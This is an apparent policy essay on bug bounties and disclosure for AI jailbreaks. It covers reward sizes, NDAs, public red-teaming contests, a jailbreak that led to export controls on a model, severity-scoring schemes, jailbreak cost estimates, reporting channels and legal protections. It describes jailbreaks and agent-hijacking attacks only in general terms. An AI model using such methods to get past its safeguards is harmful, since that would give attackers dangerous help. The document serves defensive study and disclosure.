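Longer contests have a similar problem, because a model and its safeguards can change after testing ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want companies to run bounties all year instead of for a month or two at a time. They also want bounties to include cyber as well as CBRN jailbreaks. OpenAI's programme now runs all year but still covers only selected models. Under the July rules, someone who found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in August could earn nothing, even if customers were still using the model.

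A permanent programme may also attract people who want free access to a model more than they want to test it. In counting red-teaming attempts, *Constitutional Classifiers++* left out anyone whose requests the classifiers had refused at most 5% of the time, in case they were using the bounty for something else. A company can review such accounts without closing the programme to everyone.

Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that could help with biological weapons and that others have posted on public forums. This is a useful addition to any bounty, because people who see a dangerous post may have no skill at jailbreaking and no interest in joining a contest.

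### What $50,000 means next to other rewards

OpenAI pays $50,000 for a biological jailbreak, more than its $30,000 maximum for an ordinary critical security flaw in a core product. That is half the base reward for an exceptional flaw, and Pogorelec reports that bonuses can raise the reward for such a flaw to $172,000. The amounts are therefore closer than the headline figures suggest, but the other terms favour the security researcher. OpenAI can pay many people for different security flaws, and it adds bonuses for good reports and loyalty. OpenAI (2025) also promises a transparent disclosure process that credits people who report security flaws, whereas biological jailbreakers must sign an NDA.

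OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty pays much less, at most $7,500 according to the journalist Tom Quinn. It covers attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks someone's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account bans. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, and gives as examples ones that produce rude language or facts anyone could find with a search engine.

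Those examples justify rejecting trivial reports, but they don't explain why the programme also leaves out serious ones. OpenAI directs people interested in those to its private campaigns. It may also pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear, separate fix. A jailbreak often has no such fix, so its finder can't count on this exception. Somebody who finds a serious biological jailbreak by accident would have to apply to the private programme and sign the NDA for a chance of being paid.

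It is hard to know whether $50,000 is enough. In 2025 Anthropic said it would monitor black markets to see whether jailbreaks were worth more there than its bounty paid. It said it might raise its rewards if they were, or if too few people were taking part. This would be a useful check, but it would miss secret sales and experts who stay away because they have better-paid work.

### The dispute over NDAs

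Secrecy makes sense in a biological jailbreak bounty because participants may see answers that nobody should publish, and their methods may work on other companies' models. Anthropic says it can often block a jailbreak in 1 to 10 days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is dangerous, but object that the NDAs go much further and never expire. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent, and OpenAI's 2025 terms cover every prompt, answer, finding and message. They quote Katie Moussouris, who asks why anyone would "sign an NDA for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms protect the companies' reputations more than the public, because governments and users can't learn how often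 the safeguards fail or how quickly the companies fix them.

Anthropic's conduct gives some support to this criticism. Three days after its public challenge ended, the company published the results and described in general terms the strategies that had worked. It named the winners five days later. Disclosure was less risky here than it would be for a flaw in a product, because the safeguard was a demonstration. Still, the example suggests that a company can tell the public something about a jailbreak and credit its finder without revealing the full method.

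After the US government's action against Claude Fable 5, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can send a report without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme offers credit but no payment, whereas Anthropic pays for CBRN findings on condition that researchers keep them confidential.

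Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks because the government was pressuring it, not because the risk was lower. The pressure probably mattered, but cyber jailbreaks also differ from weapons jailbreaks. Software owners can repair a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, while no fix makes weapon instructions harmless. That justifies keeping the model's answers about weapons secret, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a tester from telling a government about a jailbreak, or from saying, once the company has fixed a safeguard, that it had a serious flaw.

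Their claim that people outside the bounties have nowhere to report a CBRN jailbreak is a little too strong in Anthropic's case. The company's public security policy, dated May 2026, excludes jailbreaks from payment but gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. An outsider with dangerous material may still reasonably want more than an email address.

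It is unclear how many people the NDAs deter. In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, disclosure rules ranked low among bug hunters' complaints, which suggests that many professionals would sign for enough money. Academic biologists may be less willing, and so may people who already have a jailbreak and want to keep control of it. OpenAI and Anthropic could learn more by asking people who decline an invitation why they declined.

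Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA. It would cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let testers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Testers could also tell governments and other affected developers at any time. This seems better than the present terms. Even a general description may help a skilled attacker, so the company should be able to ask for changes to the wording. That right should have a time limit, because without one it would become another permanent ban.

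### Gray Swan's public contests

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company, runs the best-known open alternative. In September 2024 it launched its Arena, a website where anyone could compete for money by getting AI models to break their rules. It relaunched the site in October 2026 with its largest contest yet (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, more than five times what Anthropic paid out in its public challenge.

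The contest was about hijacking AI agents, not weapons. A participant could prove success by making an agent misbehave in a simulated environment, which produces no instructions for an attacker to copy. Gray Swan also released new scenarios each week until November 2, so participants couldn't spend the whole contest fitting their attacks to one known set. An open contest on biological weapons would be much harder to run safely. Gray Swan keeps some tests private, sometimes using models without safeguards, and has vetted participants sign NDAs for them.

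Open contests can find talent that a private programme would overlook. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, who might not have stood out in an application that asked for experience in biology or security. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to test leading models has since shrunk, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The Arena still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said keeping them engaged has taken a lot of work.

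The new Arena therefore offers beginner exercises, certificates and, for the best participants, invitations to paid testing work. Companies that run private CBRN bounties could recruit from contests like this. A record of beating safeguards on harmless tasks is better evidence of skill than a 150-word plan. It doesn't show whether someone can keep a secret, so the companies would still have to vet anyone they invite.

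## Who judges how serious a finding is

How severe a jailbreak is judged to be affects what its finder earns, how quickly the company acts and whether a government hears about it. The company that owns the model normally makes this judgement. In June 2026 the US government made its own, and a leading model went offline for more than two weeks while the government and the company negotiated.

### The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

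Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available only to a small group of security partners. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. No government had used such powers against an AI model before, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June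 30.

Anthropic at first called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had seen only verbal evidence. After studying the report, it said every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. It added that the jailbreak had reached only the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

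The government gave a less detailed explanation. Officials said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS writes that they acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. CNAS also mentions researchers at several other companies, while Anthropic names only Amazon in its account. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This approval applied to the repaired model and did not settle how serious the original jailbreak had been.

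Katie Moussouris read the White House's report at Anthropic's request, without pay. In a passage from The Atlantic reproduced by Willison (2026), she says the report described experts asking Fable to help find and patch bugs, which was "the model working as intended". Her view deserves weight, although Anthropic chose whom to ask. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's technical staff had a higher opinion of the original safeguards than the order implied, but Anthropic is our only source for CAISI's opinion.

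Both sides accepted that Fable 5 had found the vulnerabilities. Whether that was dangerous depended on what an attacker could already do with other models. Anthropic published its comparison only on the day the controls ended. If a neutral body had made the comparison in the first few days, the government might have left the model online, or had a better public case for its order.

### What a suspension does to the developer's incentives

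If a model earns $10 million a day, an 18-day suspension costs its developer $180 million. A jailbreak with even a 1% chance of causing such a suspension therefore has an expected cost of $1.8 million, which is 36 times OpenAI's $50,000 prize for a biological jailbreak. A developer should therefore be willing to pay much more to hear of a jailbreak before officials do, while it still has time to fix the flaw and find out what other models can do. Anthropic has responded partly by creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

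The same costs tempt a developer to dismiss reports. Let *A* be the cost of admitting that a flaw is serious, which includes bad publicity and a stricter classifier that annoys customers. If the developer dismisses the report, there is a chance *q* that the truth comes out anyway, at a cost of *D*. Dismissal pays when

*qD* < *A*.

If *A* is $1 million and *D* is $180 million, dismissal pays only when *q* is below about 0.6%. An NDA that stops testers from telling a government lowers *q* and so makes dismissal more attractive, which is another reason to let testers under an NDA talk to governments. Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks raises *q*, because finders can tell other developers and eventually publish.

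Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers often grade jailbreaks by unpublished rules, and that one developer may dismiss a finding another would rate as top severity. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, tests models for many developers before release. By their account, the developers listen but dispute severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are party to these disputes, but the developers have a clear conflict of interest, since they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Fear of liability for known flaws may add to that conflict.

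People who report findings can have bad incentives too. A rival company, or a tester whose claim the developer rejected, could exaggerate a finding to officials. This can do more damage if the government acts quickly without checking the report.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In July it published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes.

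| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The model does expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Using the method takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
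| Discoverability | The method takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means four, a critical jailbreak is 64 times as serious as a low one.

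The total score sets a minimum severity level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other unfixed flaws. This rule stops a developer from scoring a jailbreak as high and then arguing it down to medium, but the developer can still argue about the scores that go into the total. Capability gain is the most important of these scores, because a zero there ends the scoring and makes the finding CJS-0 regardless of the other axes.

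How serious a finding is depends heavily on what it is compared with. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have counted as serious in December 2021 but rates CJS-0 today.

Comparing a finding with the tools attackers already have is a sensible way to measure added risk, but it rewards delay. A jailbreak that gives attackers something new in June may give them nothing new by December, after rivals have released better models, so a developer that takes six months to grade it could honestly call it harmless. Graders should therefore compare the finding with the tools that were available on the day the report arrived.

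The choice of comparison would also have decided the Fable 5 dispute. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon jailbreak gave no capability gain and would rate CJS-0. Anthropic may well be correct, but it ran the tests itself and helped write the scale, which favors its position. An outside body could repeat the tests without learning much that is hazardous, because they mostly involve weaker models already on sale.

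### Why pay should not follow the score

Discoverability is useful for deciding how fast to respond, since a method that anyone can copy from a website needs a fix sooner than one that a single researcher knows. Basing pay on it would be a mistake, because that would reward finders for publishing what the company most wants kept confidential. Suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4 and a bounty pays $2,000 a point. A jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 2 for ease of weaponization would earn $14,000 if its finder kept it confidential. If the finder posted it online before reporting it, its discoverability score would rise from 0 to 4, and the payment would rise by $8,000 to $22,000.

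No programme is known to pay this way. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, the obvious place to use the scale, pays nothing. A company that wanted to pay by severity could use the first three axes and make confidentiality a condition of payment.

The axis is ambiguous even when no money is involved. A method that is very easy to find, but that a trusted reporter keeps quiet, fits the descriptions of both the highest and lowest scores. A zero would make sense only if one person's silence kept the method secret, but other people may find it within weeks. It would be better to base the score on how likely someone else is to find the method, which would also prevent an NDA from lowering a jailbreak's score.

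0DIN, which runs a jailbreak bounty, uses a score from 0 to 10 that avoids the incentive to publish. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula as

10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*).

*BV* is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, *BM* is the share of tested models it affects, and *RT* is the share of tested subjects on which it works. 0DIN includes *FD* to account for how dangerous the output is. Posting the method online changes none of these values. The formula encourages finders to check other companies' models, because a jailbreak that affects all five vendors scores at least two points more than one that affects a single vendor. The results are useful to those companies if somebody passes them on. The weight on output is riskier for weapons jailbreaks, because it could encourage testers to draw out more dangerous answers.

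### Other scales and who should own them

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the criteria as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft, but the article doesn't list the fourth, discoverability. If the Forum has left it out, finders can't raise a score by publishing, so the score is a safer basis for paying them. Companies would then need to track separately which methods are already circulating.

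CNAS proposed four different axes in June. Universality is the range of requests on which a jailbreak works, and depth is whether it lasts for one reply, a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting help is, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. Depth is a useful addition, because a model that keeps misbehaving through a long task can do far more for an attacker than one that gives a single bad answer. Diffusion rises with publication, as discoverability does, but that is appropriate for a scale that CNAS wants to guide a government's response.

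The Forum's proposal has broader backing than one company's draft, but AI developers still control it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that people will distrust a scale owned by the companies it grades, and suggests having an established security organisation run it, such as the non-profit OWASP. The newsletter's writer has a stake in this suggestion as a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project. That project's founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so developers would have less influence under OWASP but would still have some.

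Resilient Cyber's warning about how people use scores is more persuasive. CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. The newsletter cites research in which choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, and notes that the US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS. A jailbreak's risk likewise depends on the setting. A jailbreak that would only embarrass a company in a customer-service chatbot could be disastrous in a model that controls live computer systems. The setting matters less for weapons instructions, because the harm happens outside the system the model runs in.

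Developers also have to guess what the government would consider serious. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced models but didn't release it. Some secrecy may be justified if the tests are sensitive. But when the threshold is secret, companies can't tell which reports might lead them to lose a product, and researchers don't know which ones officials would want to hear about.

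### The developer, a panel or a price

The developer has advantages as a judge. It can run the jailbreak on the exact version the finder attacked and compare the answer with an unguarded model's, without showing hazardous text to anyone new. An outside grader would take longer and increase the number of people who could leak the method. The developer's grade is probably good enough for the many reports that are trivial or plainly serious.

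Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an appeals process for the rest. The developer would publish its grading rules, and a finder who disagreed with a grade could ask an independent expert to apply them. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include each case in its published statistics. A developer that regularly marked findings down would therefore damage its reputation, even though the public had not seen the jailbreaks.

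Finders who have been paid, or who were never going to be paid, may not bother to appeal, so the expert should also check a few reports at random. If a company had wrongly marked down 10 of 100 reports, checking 10 at random would have about a 67% chance of catching at least one. This would expose far less material than the central clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour in the longer term, because the clearing house would grade every submission. But the clearing house could judge different companies' jailbreaks by one standard.

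CNAS would have the government judge how serious a finding is. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it. The rating would determine the response, from a simple fix to identity checks for users or a shutdown. In June, this process would have supplied the missing comparison before anyone had to decide about export controls. But the NSA may have its own uses for a cyber jailbreak, so CAISI would be the better choice to do the rating.

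A price could replace some of this judgement. In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the cost of breaking it. He would offer a steadily rising reward for finding a flaw, an approach Andy Ozment later analysed as an auction. The final reward would roughly equal the cost of finding the flaw, and until someone claimed it, the cost would presumably be higher than the current offer. Nobody would have to trust the company's opinion of its own product, because anyone who thought the product was weak could try to collect the reward.

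FAR.AI has estimated such costs for AI models without setting up a market. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 across every domain tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

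A gap that large is good evidence that some companies protect their models much better than others. The figures are weaker evidence of how safe any one model is. FAR.AI cautions that they reflect how hard a jailbreak is to find with its tools, not what anyone would pay for one, and that for some models expert attackers found about ten times as many jailbreaks. Within a week of the leaderboard's launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood its tests, to help with cyberattacks. Even a true cost of $14,000 would not stop a well-funded group, and an attacker who can get the same help from Grok has no reason to spend that much.

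Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models and reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. In November 2026 the figure for chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 tries on average against Astra and 18 against Neon. Multiplying these numbers by the cost of an attempt would give the average price of one success, although a single success is much less than a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan isn't fully independent either, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind have sponsored its contests.

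All these prices measure the strength of a model's safeguards, not the seriousness of a particular finding. A $24 jailbreak does no harm if the model has no dangerous knowledge, while an expensive one may give users access to expert help. The prices are more useful for setting rewards. If finding a universal jailbreak costs $14,000 and a tester has a 50% chance of being first, a $25,000 prize is worth $12,500 on average, so the search loses money. A $50,000 prize could make it profitable. If a model can be jailbroken for $58, either prize would mostly buy more examples of a weakness the company already knows about, and the money would be better spent on improving safeguards.

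## Reporting channels and legal protection

Grading a finding fairly helps only if the finding reaches people who can act on it. Finders have to know where to send a report, and the recipient has to accept that kind of finding. Reporting shouldn't expose finders to a lawsuit or an account ban. The report then has to reach every developer whose model has the flaw and nobody else, and someone has to respond to it.

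In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI advised developers to define clearly what a programme covers, fix the weaknesses found in internal reviews before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that triage is expensive. Most AI companies are far from meeting even these basic recommendations.

### What a finder meets today

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, government agencies and independent databases. In the summer of 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even more hadn't heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.

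Only three of the 12 systems let a reporter stay anonymous: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, CERT/CC's form, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Nine allow public disclosure. The forms have between 7 fields (OpenAI's security form) and 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI), but most identify the model only by name. An engineer trying to reproduce the flaw also needs to know the model's version and how the finder accessed it, since the same model may behave differently inside another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. Recipients consider this information critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

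*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined 264 AI vendors from the product lists of the research firm Gartner and found that 96 of them (36%) offered no way to report a vulnerability. It classes 46 vendors as "proactive" because they say which AI flaws they accept reports about, 115 as "silent" because they take reports but don't mention AI, and 103 as "restrictive" because they reject AI reports or have no reporting channel.

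Most model providers are in the proactive group, so the overall figures make the leading developers look worse than they are. But a proactive vendor may only be clear about which reports it refuses. The study found that model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, was in scope 90% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output and 27% for jailbreaks. The team also compared the policies with 320 real incidents and found that vendors concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, while most public incidents concern harmful content. Reporting channels therefore often don't accept reports of the kind of failure the public hears about most.

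Among the large developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google says jailbreaks need long-term work and relies on reporting tools inside its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. A thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe answers gave no acknowledgement, and a form for unlawful content warned that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe the jailbreak method, so an engineer would learn that an answer was bad but not how to prevent others like it.

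Trivial jailbreaks are so numerous that reporting channels have reason to set a high bar, such as requiring a universal method or a CBRN subject, but not to turn away the few reports that meet it.

### Reports that went unanswered

Other researchers have had experiences similar to that of Barton-Cooper, who received an automated reply from xAI in 2025. Futurism reports that the researchers Michael Fire and Lior Rokach warned leading developers about a universal jailbreak and found the response "underwhelming". Some companies never replied, and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* describes an older case, in which a team reported a flaw in several companies' language software and most didn't fix it at the time.

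These are the finders' own accounts, and people who got a prompt reply have less reason to write about it. The cases show that serious reports can go unanswered, but not how often. A developer could make that clear by publishing how many reports it receives and how long it takes to reply.

Anthropic has better reporting channels than most, but a researcher complained in December 2026 about how it handled jailbreak reports. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item bylined "newsbot", attributes the complaint to the researcher's account in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The researcher had worked with staff at CERT/CC and found seven jailbreaks that affected various models, including two that worked on Claude. Anthropic marked the reports "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market flotation, the researcher retried one of the two, called Inception, and says that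 exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. The researcher also says that Anthropic didn't answer later reports.

CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) independently confirms part of this story, that Inception affected several companies' services. Cullen, who wrote the note, credits Dave Kuszmar with reporting the jailbreak, so Kuszmar is probably the researcher behind the complaint. Cullen also records that various vendors gave statements and changed their services to block it. The note is from April 2025, so it can't confirm that the jailbreak works again or that Anthropic ignored anyone. Those claims rest on the researcher's word, and Anthropic may see the matter differently.

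If the claim is right, the most likely explanation is that a developer replaces its models every few months, and a fix trained into one model may not carry over to the next. Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which check each new version for old bugs. An AI company could do the same with its old jailbreak reports, and should then state which model version a "resolved" report applies to. The finder also needs a way to reopen a case, preferably through a coordinator who has the original report and can ask the company for an answer.

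The CERT/CC notes also show that such coordination can work. In another case Kuszmar reported, CERT/CC published a statement from OpenAI, which had mitigated the flaw and thanked the finder. Kuszmar got public credit, a vendor response and a dated record without an NDA.

### One report to many developers

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that finders don't have to fill in a different form for each company. It turns one submission into reports for several recipients. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does involve such images, FLARE-AI stops the process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are required, and a thorough report can fill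 about 30.

FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' computers can read. If the reporter names a particular model, FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to the model's developer and to relevant coordinators, security teams and incident databases. The reporter chooses among them, and FLARE-AI sends the report by email or directly into the recipient's software. It keeps no copy by default. A reporter can also download the file without giving a name and deliver it some other way.

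Staff from CERT/CC and Google co-authored the project, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave advice, which improves the chance that recipients will read the reports. The team tested the form by having security researchers submit flaws they had found earlier, then used their complaints to improve the wording. There is no evidence yet that the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Sending a jailbreak to more people makes a leak more likely. Suppose four people handle a report at each organisation that receives it, and each person has a 1% chance of leaking it. If only one developer gets the report, the chance of a leak is about 4%. If six developers, a coordinator and a government agency get it, the chance is about 28%. If attackers have a 10% chance of finding the method unaided, then by the earlier test, the search is worthwhile in this second case only if a fix succeeds at least 71% of the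 time, compared with 26% when only one developer gets the report.

But telling only one developer can be worse. If the method works on six companies' models and only one company blocks it, an attacker can switch to any of the other five. The chance that the fix prevents the harm is then close to zero, so even a small risk of a leak is too much. The finding has to go to every affected developer, and having fewer readers at each organisation limits the risk. With one named recipient at each of the six developers and two at the coordinator, the chance of a leak falls to about 8%, and the fix has to succeed at least 41% of the time for sharing the finding to be worthwhile.

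FLARE-AI's suggested recipients suit ordinary flaws better than CBRN jailbreaks. An incident database exists to inform the public, so a method that nobody should publish doesn't belong in one. For hazardous findings, the form could first send a short notice that names the models and roughly how serious the problem is, but leaves out the method. Each developer would then name one person to receive the rest over a secure connection. The coordinator could also test the method on other companies' models before deciding who needs it, because the finder may have guessed wrong about which models are affected.

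One-click routing also multiplies the time wasted on bad reports. If someone takes a few seconds to send a fabricated jailbreak to 20 organisations, and each spends half an hour on it, ten hours of skilled work are lost. A single coordinator that checks reports before forwarding them would reduce this waste but delay genuine reports.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the routing and that centralising information about flaws could attract attackers. FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the reports, so it has no collection for attackers to target, but the inboxes that receive the reports remain at risk.

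### Permission to test

Most developers' terms of service forbid users from seeking harmful answers or getting around safeguards. A tester who does so can lose their account and could in theory be sued. For an academic, losing the account may mean losing access to the system they are studying. Many companies' security policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that if the same policy excludes jailbreaks, it is unclear whether the promise covers someone looking for one.

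In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The first is legal: AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith testers who follow normal disclosure practice. The second is technical and would protect testers' accounts, either by having an independent body approve testers in advance or by giving suspended testers a proper appeal. A 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours, and a shared system for passing reports on. FLARE-AI is largely an attempt to build the standard reports and the shared system.

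Companies have only partly adopted these protections. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, but the limits remained vague. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that companies can adopt for their own systems. Protecting testers' accounts is harder because the software that bans attackers can't easily distinguish testers from attackers.

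It is also the more important protection for CBRN work, and the easier one to abuse. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to keep an account open, attackers would claim it too. Approving researchers in advance avoids this problem but excludes people who find a jailbreak by accident. A company could promise to restore their accounts if they reported the method within a few days and before the company contacted them. They would also have to have stopped once they had enough evidence to show that the safeguard failed. Someone who went on to collect a full set of weapon instructions would get no protection.

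A company can promise not to sue a tester, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or a rival from suing if the tester also tried the rival's model. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, but the policy covers research on security flaws, and a jailbreak may not count as one. A legislature could settle this by giving jailbreak research the same protection and requiring testers to report their findings privately.

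### Why a developer may prefer not to know

A company may leave an emailed report unanswered because its safety team is overworked, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest it may also avoid reading the report so that it can say it didn't know. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting a model's risks because the record could "help plaintiffs establish negligence".

Whether ignorance pays depends on how much the record adds to the company's liability. Suppose a jailbreak leads to a disaster. If the company had ignored the report, a court would hold it liable with probability *u*. If it had read the report and failed to fix the flaw, that probability would be *k*. Let *f* be the chance that reading the report leads to a fix in time. Reading then lowers the company's expected liability when

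(1 − *f*)*k* < *u*.

If reading the report raises the chance of liability from 20% to 60%, the company has to expect a fix to work more than two thirds of the time to benefit from reading it. It would therefore want to hear about a jailbreak it could block next week, but might prefer not to hear about one with no near-term fix. That is dangerous because a flaw the company can't repair may be a reason to restrict the model.

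The remedy is to make *u* as large as *k*. If courts treated a company as knowing about any report that reached its published address, any chance of a fix would make reading the report worthwhile. A coordinator can help by keeping dated proof of delivery, so that the company can't claim ignorance. Finders who contact a company privately should keep the same proof, and an automated reply may be enough to show that the report arrived.

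Reducing companies' liability across the board would also remove their reason to avoid reports, but it would weaken their reason to fix the flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI, and later backed away from its support after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill. It would be better to protect a company only if it had promptly acknowledged the report of a flaw and acted on it.

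### Staff who report their own company

Employees see things that outsiders can't, such as a report the company marked as trivial or a fix it abandoned. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting concerns. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

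The biggest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Outsiders who email a developer about a flaw have no right to a reply.

The main gap in SB 53's special whistleblower protection is that it doesn't cover contractors or bounty participants, who do much of the testing, or an engineer in another department who happens to see an ignored report. California's general whistleblower law may protect that engineer if the company broke the law. The state must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, but these mostly involve harm that has already happened, so a newly found jailbreak wouldn't normally qualify.

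European law covers more people. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, volunteers and job applicants who report wrongdoing they learn of through their work, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. An organisation that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. An agreement can't waive these rights, so an NDA shouldn't stop a contracted red teamer from telling a regulator about a breach. It is less clear whether someone who finds a flaw by entering a bounty in their spare time has learned of it through work.

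The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A jailbreak isn't in itself a breach of the Act, but if a company knowingly left a dangerous one open, that could be evidence that it had failed to meet this requirement. The EU Whistleblower Directive sometimes protects workers who go public, for example when the authorities haven't acted, but only if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. A worker could usually justify saying that a company had ignored a serious flaw, but would find it hard to argue that publishing the jailbreak method was necessary.

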